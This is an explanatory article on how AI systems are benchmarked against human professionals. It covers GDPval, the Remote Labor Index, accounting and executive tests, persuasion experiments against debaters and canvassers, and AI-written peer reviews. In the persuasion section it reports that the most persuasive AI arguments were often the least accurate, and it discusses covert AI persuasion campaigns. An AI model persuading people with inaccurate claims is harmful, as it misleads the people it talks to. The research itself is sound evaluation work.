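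For its next study, Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO, and then to compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, according to EconoTimes. If the system's assessment points to a tumour and the physician's to indigestion, the comparison will record a disagreement, but finding out who was right may take months of follow-up.

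## Professional work samples graded by professionals

No later event can settle which of two legal memos or slide decks is better, the way a patient's later history can settle which diagnosis was right. Evaluators therefore ask people from the same occupation to compare the AI system's version with another professional's. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched or beaten professionals in 85% of such comparisons on the GDPval benchmark. But it completed only 6% of the freelance projects in another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, to a standard a client would accept.

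### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. It draws them from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector it takes up to five occupations with the highest total pay, counting only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital.

OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks. Those accepted had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI says it paid them well but gives no figures. Each expert wrote a request based on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a report. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports and some images into a report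 on an insurance claim. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which the experts estimate take a professional about seven hours on average.

For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabeled human and AI deliverables. A comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes gave its own name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

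Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had about 39% and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Random picks would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is only moderate agreement on work that took graders an hour to assess.

### What a 50% win rate means

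Suppose graders care only about correctness and pick at random when both versions are right or both are wrong. If the model is right with probability a and the professional with probability b, the model's win rate is 50% + (a − b)/2. This is 50% whenever the two are equally accurate, whether both are right 95% of the time or 40%.

Graders also care about presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude won more often, so a higher win rate doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

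OpenAI asked new experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 lost. They judged roughly half of the deliverables acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% were unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in practice, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, the new experts thought the model's version was better. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and 2% were catastrophic. Nobody rated the professionals' deliverables in this way, so their rate of unusable work is unknown.

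Counting ties as successes also raises the score that represents parity above 50%. If two equally good workers tie in 14% of comparisons, each wins 43% and scores 57% on wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% in 2025 was therefore further from parity than it appears. GPT-5.2 Pro had passed parity by February 2026, when *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) listed it at 60% wins and 14% ties.

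A model that reaches parity matches a single professional's version of each task. If five professionals did each task and the grader compared the model's version with the best of the five, an equally skilled model would come first only one time in six. Many employers would be happy with one competent version, but a law firm that has a partner review every memo is used to a higher standard.

Checking the model's work also takes time. On the 220 tasks, professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, while GPT-5 needed between four and five minutes to produce one. If somebody tries GPT-5 first and redoes every task that it loses, the average time falls to about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. Even if GPT-5 never lost, checking would still take 109 minutes, so the work would go about 3.6 times as fast, compared with 90 times if nobody checked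 it. The calculation understates the benefit of GPT-5 because it treats usable but weaker work as worthless, though it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports later GDPval win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports other tests of professional work but not GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) was still running the tasks on new models that month, but its version leaves out the human deliverables and has an AI judge compare the models with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models over time, so that scores would never reach a ceiling. This works for ranking models, but the scores then don't show how the models compare with professionals.

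### Freelance projects that clients paid for

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work instead of commissioning it. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, who on average had worked more than 2,300 hours there and earned about $23,000. The team paid them an average of $41 for each old project, including the client's brief, the input files and the final product. The original work had cost about $630 per project on average, so the human versions were made for real clients and real money. A few projects came from other sources, and the final set has 240 projects.

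Evaluators look at the brief, the freelancer's version and the AI version, and they know which is which. The AI version passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators vote on each project, taking about 11 minutes on average.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper projects, so it earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the systems, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who wanted eight minutes.

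The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly everything failed, and two people who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about as often. The evaluators can't have been guessing, because a majority of three would then have passed fewer than one project in 300, and more than that passed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work gets better, which would make later scores harder to trust.

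The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed 41.3% for that model. This is the record, well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were at about 21%.

Better working conditions explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents when it scored only 4%. In the mid-2026 round, Fable 5 also passed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5, so most of the improvement since Opus 4.5 probably comes from the models.

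### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The benchmarks differ in several ways at once:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, writing, spreadsheets | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Value of the human's time | About $54 an hour | About $22 an hour |
| Judges | People from the same occupation, blind | Trained evaluators and subject experts, not blind |
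| Success | Preferred to the human version, or tied | As good as the human version and acceptable to a client |

The skill of the people can't explain the gap. GDPval's professionals are the more expensive group, and models caught up with them first.

The Remote Labor Index has a stricter pass mark, but this doesn't explain much of the gap either. To pass, a deliverable must be usable and must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. About 18% of GPT-5's deliverables on GDPval were unfit for use, so roughly 82% were at least acceptable if all its winning and tied deliverables were usable. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 passed on 1.7% of the projects, about 80 percentage points lower.

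Task length is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. GDPval's win rates fall as tasks get longer, while the Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects did not fall as human working time rose. Models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a set of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers that take an expert only about two hours. The best score there was 30% in February 2026, compared with 74% on GDPval.

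That leaves the kind of work as the main explanation. An AI system can reread a report it wrote, but to check an animation or a 3D model it has to operate the right software and notice what looks wrong. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. The few early successes included report writing, logos, simple audio editing and interactive charts, which need less of this checking.

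Neither benchmark measures how well a system finds out what the client wants. GDPval puts everything relevant into the request, and when OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores on either benchmark to mean that people will delegate separate tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that whole jobs will disappear.

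The Remote Labor Index also has no human score to compare with 41.3%. Like the mathematicians who supplied First Proof's problems, the freelancers have a perfect record by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes misread it, miss the deadline or produce something worse. The 41.3% score would be close to the human level if second freelancers passed 60% of the time, but far below it if they passed 95% of the time. Repeating even 50 projects at the original average price would cost about $32,000.

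### Twelve accountants on a test built to be hard for AI

In Mercor's study, 12 junior accountants took a test they had not written. It had only four tasks, each a simulated month-end close in which the accountant searches a company's files for the right numbers, does the calculations and fills in a table. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours, and the model finished each attempt in under ten minutes.

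Mercor sells expert labour, much of it to companies that build and test AI. Barton writes that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to create, which benefits Mercor. Reporting that licensed accountants did badly is less obviously in the company's interest, and Barton says it considered not publishing the result. The study was meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement.

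Mercor simplified the tasks for the study, but they came from a benchmark whose writers had added details that models tend to miss. People miss these details too, and one error can cause others. If a table has ten figures, each depends on the one before, and an accountant gets each step right 80% of the time, the expected score is only 36%. The true error rates are unknown, but people who do most steps correctly could still average 37%.

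The writers had expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The participants scored slightly above the junior estimate, which is evidence that they were trying. All were certified public accountants, with an average of five and a half years of experience, so the typical participant would have met GDPval's four-year minimum.

The participants are a reasonable stand-in for an accountant working through an unfamiliar company's files alone and without AI. They had no client or colleague to ask. They don't represent the company's own accountant, who already knows where the numbers are, or a department where a senior colleague reviews the table before it goes out. METR found a similar difference between contractors and the people who maintained its code. A mid-level accountant might do better, but the paper's figure of 55% is a guess that nobody has checked by measurement.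 Since the best participant reached only about 90%, even a strong accountant would probably not have beaten the model on these four tasks.

### Executives who wrote the marking scheme

In August 2026, a study of business decisions, *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It had 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management write 413 questions from their own experience in Europe. The expert who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. Two other experts graded every answer against the checklist and on a general five-point scale for qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the scale.

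The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. The experts scored 92.4%, but on only 33 questions, for which the authors wrote ideal answers. Fable 5 solved 39.4% of those 33, which is 53 points below the experts.

Those experts were answering their own questions and knew what was on the checklist because they had written it, while the models had to answer without it. The selection also worked against the models, because each question had to be hard for a model but not for a person. Authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the items, which took about 30 attempts on average.

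One published example shows how specific a checklist can be. The task is to write a one-page memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Among other things, the checklist requires the investment for each of five years broken down by component, a comparison of labour costs with and without the expansion, and a remedy for each of the main risks. A sensible executive might leave out half of this to keep the memo to a page. The two graders found that a model's answer met about two of the eight items, but they disagreed about its quality, rating its practicality 5 and 2 out of 5.

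On the 33 questions, the experts scored only slightly higher than Fable 5 on the general scale, which doesn't depend on the author's list (4.33 against 4.04). On the checklists, the experts met 94.9% of the items and Fable 5 met 54.8%, so most of the model's failures must have come from the checklists.

Some evidence suggests a real difference in judgment. Graders who didn't know which answer was human ranked the expert's answer first 74% of the time and Fable 5's first 9% of the time. But they had also marked each answer against the author's checklist, which may have influenced their view of what a good answer should include. Agreement between graders was weak, with a correlation of 0.29 for scores on the general scale and 0.52 for the checklists.

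The experts' pay raises a smaller doubt. They received a fixed monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in their countries. That is an odd rate for people who represent the judgment of senior executives, though it doesn't show that they lacked experience.

Mercor's accountants and EuroExec's experts were both graded against detailed marking schemes written to be hard for models. EuroExec's experts, who had written their scheme, scored 92%, while Mercor's accountants, who had not, scored 37%. Accounting and business strategy are different enough that authorship may not explain the whole gap, but it very likely explains some of it. GPQA avoided this problem by having a second specialist answer each question. Arnal and colleagues could do the same by giving their 33 questions to executives who have never seen the checklists. If those executives also solved about 90%, the models would be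 missing something that good executives know. If they solved about 40%, like Fable 5, the checklists would mostly record what their writers happened to think of.

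## Persuasion: AI against debaters and canvassers

Evaluators can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion, letting somebody try to change it, and asking again, so they don't need a marking scheme. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare AI systems with the best human persuaders the team could recruit, including world champion debaters. The team, mostly from Oxford University and AISI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which human and AI persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The team registered its plans before collecting data, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

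Earlier comparisons had used weaker human baselines. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid ordinary online workers to talk quiz-takers into choosing a particular answer, with a bonus for success. Quiz-takers chose that answer 59.9% of the time with a human persuader and 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's lead was three times as large when the answer it had to promote was wrong. Professional persuaders might have done much better than the online workers.

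### Measuring a change of mind

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money. The rating was the average of three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then paired each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. They rated their agreement again after the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

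The reported effect is the difference in final agreement between people who talked to a persuader and people who had the neutral chat, adjusted for their first rating and the issue. The study needs the neutral chat because answers shift a little even when nobody argues. If people who start at 50 finish at 52 after a neutral chat and at 62 after a persuasive one, the effect is 10 points, not 12. This is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone might have moved 10 points, or one person in five might have moved 50 while the rest stayed put.

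About 5% of participants left before giving a final rating. In the first two experiments this happened more often with human persuaders, but the AI kept its lead even under worst-case assumptions about the people who left.

The researchers told the AI persuaders to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study by some of the same authors. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive AI arguments in that earlier study also tended to be the least accurate. The outcome measure credits a false claim as much as a true one if both change the listener's mind. In the new experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so.

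### From random workers to world champions

Hackenburg and colleagues started with 132 random laypeople, recruited online to represent the UK population and paid in the same way as Liu's persuaders. To find more persuasive people, they ran a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations. Those with the highest estimated persuasiveness advanced. The team invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

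The idea for the tournament came from forecasting, where a few amateurs called superforecasters consistently beat their peers. But workers averaged only about eight conversations each, so luck must have helped some of them advance. Reporting the winners' tournament scores would have inflated the human baseline, so the team measured the winners' persuasiveness again in new conversations.

All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for almost nine years on average. They voted on which policy stances to argue for, and every other group had to use the same ones. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for coaching. The team also hired 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

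| Group | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | None |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice | 3 hours |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Same prizes, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours | 1.5 hours |
| Coached debaters | £30 | Same prizes, plus about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 paid hours in total | 7 hours in total |
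| Professional canvassers | £140 | Same prizes | 7 days' notice | None |

For each conversation, persuaders earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone as persuasive as the AI would have earned the full £15. Any gain in persuasiveness increased the bonus, whereas METR's bonuses gave baseliners a reason to quit hard tasks.

The AI beat every group:

| Group | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead (95% interval) |
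|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The selected laypeople were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random ones, and the elite debaters were only 1.1 points more persuasive than the selected laypeople. Selecting laypeople through a tournament therefore produced a baseline nearly as strong as the elite debaters. However, the selected laypeople also had better pay, larger bonuses and three hours of practice, so selection may not explain all of the 2.5-point difference.

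The debaters are a stronger baseline for this test than the canvassers, who cost almost six times as much per hour as the selected laypeople and did no better. The canvassers' fee reflects what they can earn in their usual work, which is talking to people rather than typing to them. They also had no practice on the website and no bonus per conversation.

Debaters normally try to convince an audience or a panel of judges, not the person they are talking to. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters gave the model 51.2% of the wins and ranked it sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. The human debaters may have done better in this study because the format suited them or because the model was weaker.

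### Coaching the debaters with the AI that beat them

Chess players have learned from engines that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave the returning debaters a chance to learn from the AI. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against it and read its instructions. Nobody had told them before how persuasive they were, but now they could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written instead at any point in a transcript.

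With coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

The gap fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points when the team compared the debaters with the AI's results from the same experiment each time. The second table makes the drop look smaller, from 4.6 to 4.1, because the first figure uses the AI's average across all three experiments on attitudes, while the second uses only the experiment in which the coached debaters took part.

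Eight hours of coaching is little time to change habits built over years of competition. The result is good evidence that brief coaching isn't enough, but weak evidence about what a debater could learn in a year. Debaters also couldn't have copied much of the AI's style. Before coaching, they wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second.

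### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The same experiment therefore included a constrained AI. It waited 92 seconds on average before replying and aimed for an average of 51 words, close to the debaters' figures before coaching.

The delay was easy to program, but the models often missed the word limit. The researchers corrected for this by changing the target every day. If E is the desired average, M the model's average so far and p the share of the data already collected, the next target is (E − pM)/(1 − p). For example, if the desired average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words.

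With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is better evidence of a tie than Microsoft had for its translation system, because the interval is narrow enough to rule out a gap near 4.1 points. The AI may have been at a slight disadvantage, since its limit was based on the debaters' earlier messages and they wrote more after coaching.

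Hackenburg and colleagues think the unconstrained AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the constrained version. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims were also more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team no longer found a clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

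The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters went from roughly three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. The AI gained 4.2 points when its claims rose from 12 to 37. If the same relationship held at lower numbers, the coached debaters should have been three to four points behind the constrained AI. Either the debaters had another strength that made up for this, or the limits hurt the AI in some way besides reducing its claims.

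The limits may have made the AI harder to recognise. Participants found the constrained AI more humanlike, and a 294-word reply that arrives instantly is an obvious clue. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to an AI but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. This effect could explain some of the unconstrained AI's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought they were talking to, because most took part several times and the question might have influenced later conversations.

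The experiment also changed speed and length together. A version that sent 51 words instantly, or 294 words after a minute and a half, would help show which one matters.

### Is the AI's speed an unfair advantage?

A charity deciding whether people or an AI should answer messages on its website should use the unconstrained result, because speed and length are part of the ability it is comparing and its visitors would get the fast version of the AI.

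The constrained result is the right comparison for judging whether the AI argues better, word for word. By that measure, the AI is about level with the coached debaters. It is probably still ahead of the laypeople and canvassers, although no experiment tested the constrained AI against them.

Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a summary of the team's research, presents slowing the models down as a concrete safeguard. A speed limit would help, but the constrained AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, about 70% of the unconstrained effect. An operator could also run thousands of slow conversations at once, which no team of debaters could match, and anyone running a covert campaign could ignore the limit.

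The rules of these experiments partly determined how fast the humans could respond. The website blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and it stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign can give its volunteers prepared answers to common objections, and a volunteer can paste 200 words as quickly as ten. The unconstrained result therefore doesn't show whether the AI would beat a well-equipped human team. A test could let debaters prepare a library of their own answers and paste from it, which would keep out AI text while allowing the preparation that professionals rely on.

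### Could an exceptional person beat the AI?

An AI can be more persuasive than a group's average member but less persuasive than its best. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated the persuasiveness of each of the 275 laypeople and debaters, counting the 43 coached debaters twice, for 318 estimates in total. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

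These estimates use a statistical method that pulls each person's result towards the group average. This is sensible when somebody has held only 10 or 20 conversations, because a few easily persuaded listeners can make an average persuader look exceptional. But it also makes people who really are exceptional harder to detect. When the team repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's.

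The team dismisses these three because chance alone would produce about 16. That figure is 5% of the 318 people, the share who would pass the test by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI. Most people were clearly less persuasive, so chance should have produced fewer than 16, and the comparison doesn't rule out one or two exceptional persuaders. The next step is to have those three people hold a few hundred more conversations each.

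The team also calculated that a new person drawn from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. This estimate applies only to people like those tested, not to famous politicians, preachers or con artists.

### Raising money for charity

People who change their opinion may not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the models raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of eight for getting signatures. The AI's lead on attitudes was therefore weak evidence that it would be better at getting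 people to act.

The fourth experiment in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* tested persuasion with real donations. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or an AI that discussed something neutral, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, because this kind of information had been more effective than facts about the issue at persuading people to take political action.

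The June 2026 version of the paper reports that Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who did gave more. Participants also rated Claude more empathetic than the canvassers.

The paper describes Claude as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference between their effects. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence, so the true ratio might be well below three or far above it. Claude's lead of 10.8 pence has an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, which leaves little doubt that Claude did better.

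Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real giving. AppcoUK's record supports this objection, as it raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of £36.50 each. Asking people for £36.50 of their own money is a different task from asking for part of a £1 bonus they have just received. The experiment shows that Claude was better at getting small gifts through a text chat, which could still be useful to a charity that raises money online.

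### Typed conversations with people paid to listen

People type far more slowly than they speak. The debaters produced 54 words in 95 seconds, or 34 words per minute. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words per minute, they could have said almost 240 words in that time, close to the AI's 294. A spoken AI would also have to slow down, because nobody can follow 294 words in a second. If volume explains the AI's lead, the lead should shrink in a spoken conversation, even without any effect from tone of voice or personal warmth.

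Nobody has yet compared AI with expert human persuaders in spoken conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that an AI could change opinions through speech, but it tested only 24 people, who could also read a transcript. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI was almost always socially accommodating, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. Neither study included human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so experts would not necessarily beat AI face to face.

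The ten issues all concerned UK policy. The AI led on every one, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the stance. The persuaders were strangers to their listeners, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, about four to ten months after most of the conversations, much of the change in attitudes had gone, whether a person or an AI had produced it. The team could no longer detect any effect on donations.

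Canvassers also have to get strangers to stop and listen, and they have a great deal of practice at it. The researchers in these experiments paid people to listen, so they left out that part of the job. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that winning attention is harder than persuading people who are already paying attention. AI can write thousands of messages for almost nothing, but it saves campaigns only a modest amount once the cost of reaching people is included. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, against $100 for traditional campaigning.

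Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters who received texts from a chatbot replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, roughly the AI's effect in the experiments, the average change among all voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points. Linch gives such evidence more weight than the experiments and places current AI, across all forms of persuasion, between a typical person and a typical professional. But the low response rate doesn't show whether AI does worse than people, who also struggle to get replies from strangers. To compare them at both getting replies and persuading, researchers would have to give canvassers and an AI similar lists of people to approach and count everyone on the lists, including those who never answered.

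## Written reviews and explanations: AI against paid experts

A peer review, in which an independent researcher criticises a colleague's draft paper, has to be correct and useful to the author, whereas persuasion only has to change the listener's opinion. In October 2026 two Harvard researchers reported that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better reviews than well-paid human experts. Another AI model did nearly all of the judging, and much of the criticism of the result concerns that model.

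### Claude against paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses human reviews from rapidPeer, a service run by the Harvard institute that King directs. University faculty send it their drafts before submitting them to a journal. Specialists choose a reviewer from another institution, who reads the whole draft without knowing the author's name and writes at least a page and a half of suggestions. The service pays reviewers well and tells them that good work is likely to bring another paid assignment. The study used all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026. Ten of them had two reviews, making 134 reviews in total.

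These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review high or very high, and former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. Journal reviewers normally work unpaid and often in a hurry, so beating rapidPeer's reviewers is a harder test than beating typical journal reviewers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, cites the journal editor Paul Bloom, who thinks AI should be compared with the median reviewer, since that is the available alternative.

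Claude reviewed each manuscript once under each of two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the manuscript and rapidPeer's reviewer guidelines but no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It first decided which of seven topics, such as methods, framing and sources, applied to each paper, so that reviews of a paper without figures would not be compared on figures. It then picked the better review overall and on each topic, and rated both from 0 to 10. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times, so always favouring the first review would have produced no winners.

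EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that Claude's tuned review won 132 of the 134 pairs and that the other two had no consistent winner. One of the paper's charts appears to show 134 wins, but the difference is negligible. Claude won at least 87% of the pairs on every topic. Three former journal editors each judged ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgments.

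The AI reviews also contained fewer errors. In an audit of the matched reviews, Claude's claims were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviewers' claims. King and Worthington found no fabricated sources in the AI reviews.

### What the judges could see

GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone, without the manuscript. A judge working this way can tell whether a review is specific and constructive, but not whether it is right. For example, if a review says the paper ignores measurement error, the judge can't check whether the paper discusses it.

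King and Worthington therefore gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript and repeated the comparison. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs and no human review won in both orders. Together with the audit, this result makes it unlikely that Claude won by inventing impressive faults.

However, the audit counted a claim as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, and claims that nobody could verify stayed in the total without counting as errors. The audit could therefore catch a reviewer who misread the paper, but not one who was wrong about what specialists in the field consider normal, because the paper is unlikely to discuss that.

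The editors had not read the manuscripts either. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that people who haven't read a paper closely can't judge the scientific depth of its reviews. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. In machine translation, human work ranked differently depending on the raters' skill, so this objection deserves some weight.

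There were also only three editors. If their 30 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's win rate would be about 70% to 95%. Dolan's account suggests that all three saw the same ten pairs. If their verdicts on each pair were perfectly correlated, the 30 judgments would count as only ten, and the interval would widen to about 56% to 97%. The editors' choices support the claim that AI reviews usually look better to experienced readers, but not the near-perfect record that GPT-5.5 gave those reviews.

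### Length, style and shared taste

King and Worthington cite research showing that AI judges can prefer text written by other models, and can score fluent but generic reviews too highly on overall quality. They tested for two simple forms of bias, toward length and toward style. As Turner describes, Claude kept its lead when they compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Extra words and familiar phrasing therefore don't fully explain GPT-5.5's scores.

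The judge and the reviewer may also share a view of which criticisms matter, which is harder to rule out. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that it would share no lineage with the reviewer, but models from different companies can still make similar judgments. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared the individual criticisms in reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Two criticisms of the same paper from different models made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for criticisms from two human reviewers.

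Claude's reviews probably made many of the points GPT-5.5 would have made itself. Rewriting a human review in AI prose changes its wording but keeps its points, so the style check could not detect a bias toward reviews that make the same points as the judge. Adding more manuscripts wouldn't help much, because it would only measure the same judge's preferences more precisely. A better check would be to have several specialists read each manuscript and then compare its reviews.

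Erz also objects that an AI model generated the topics on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. Dolan says that the seven topics are rapidPeer's own and that the model only chose which ones applied, which would be a smaller problem.

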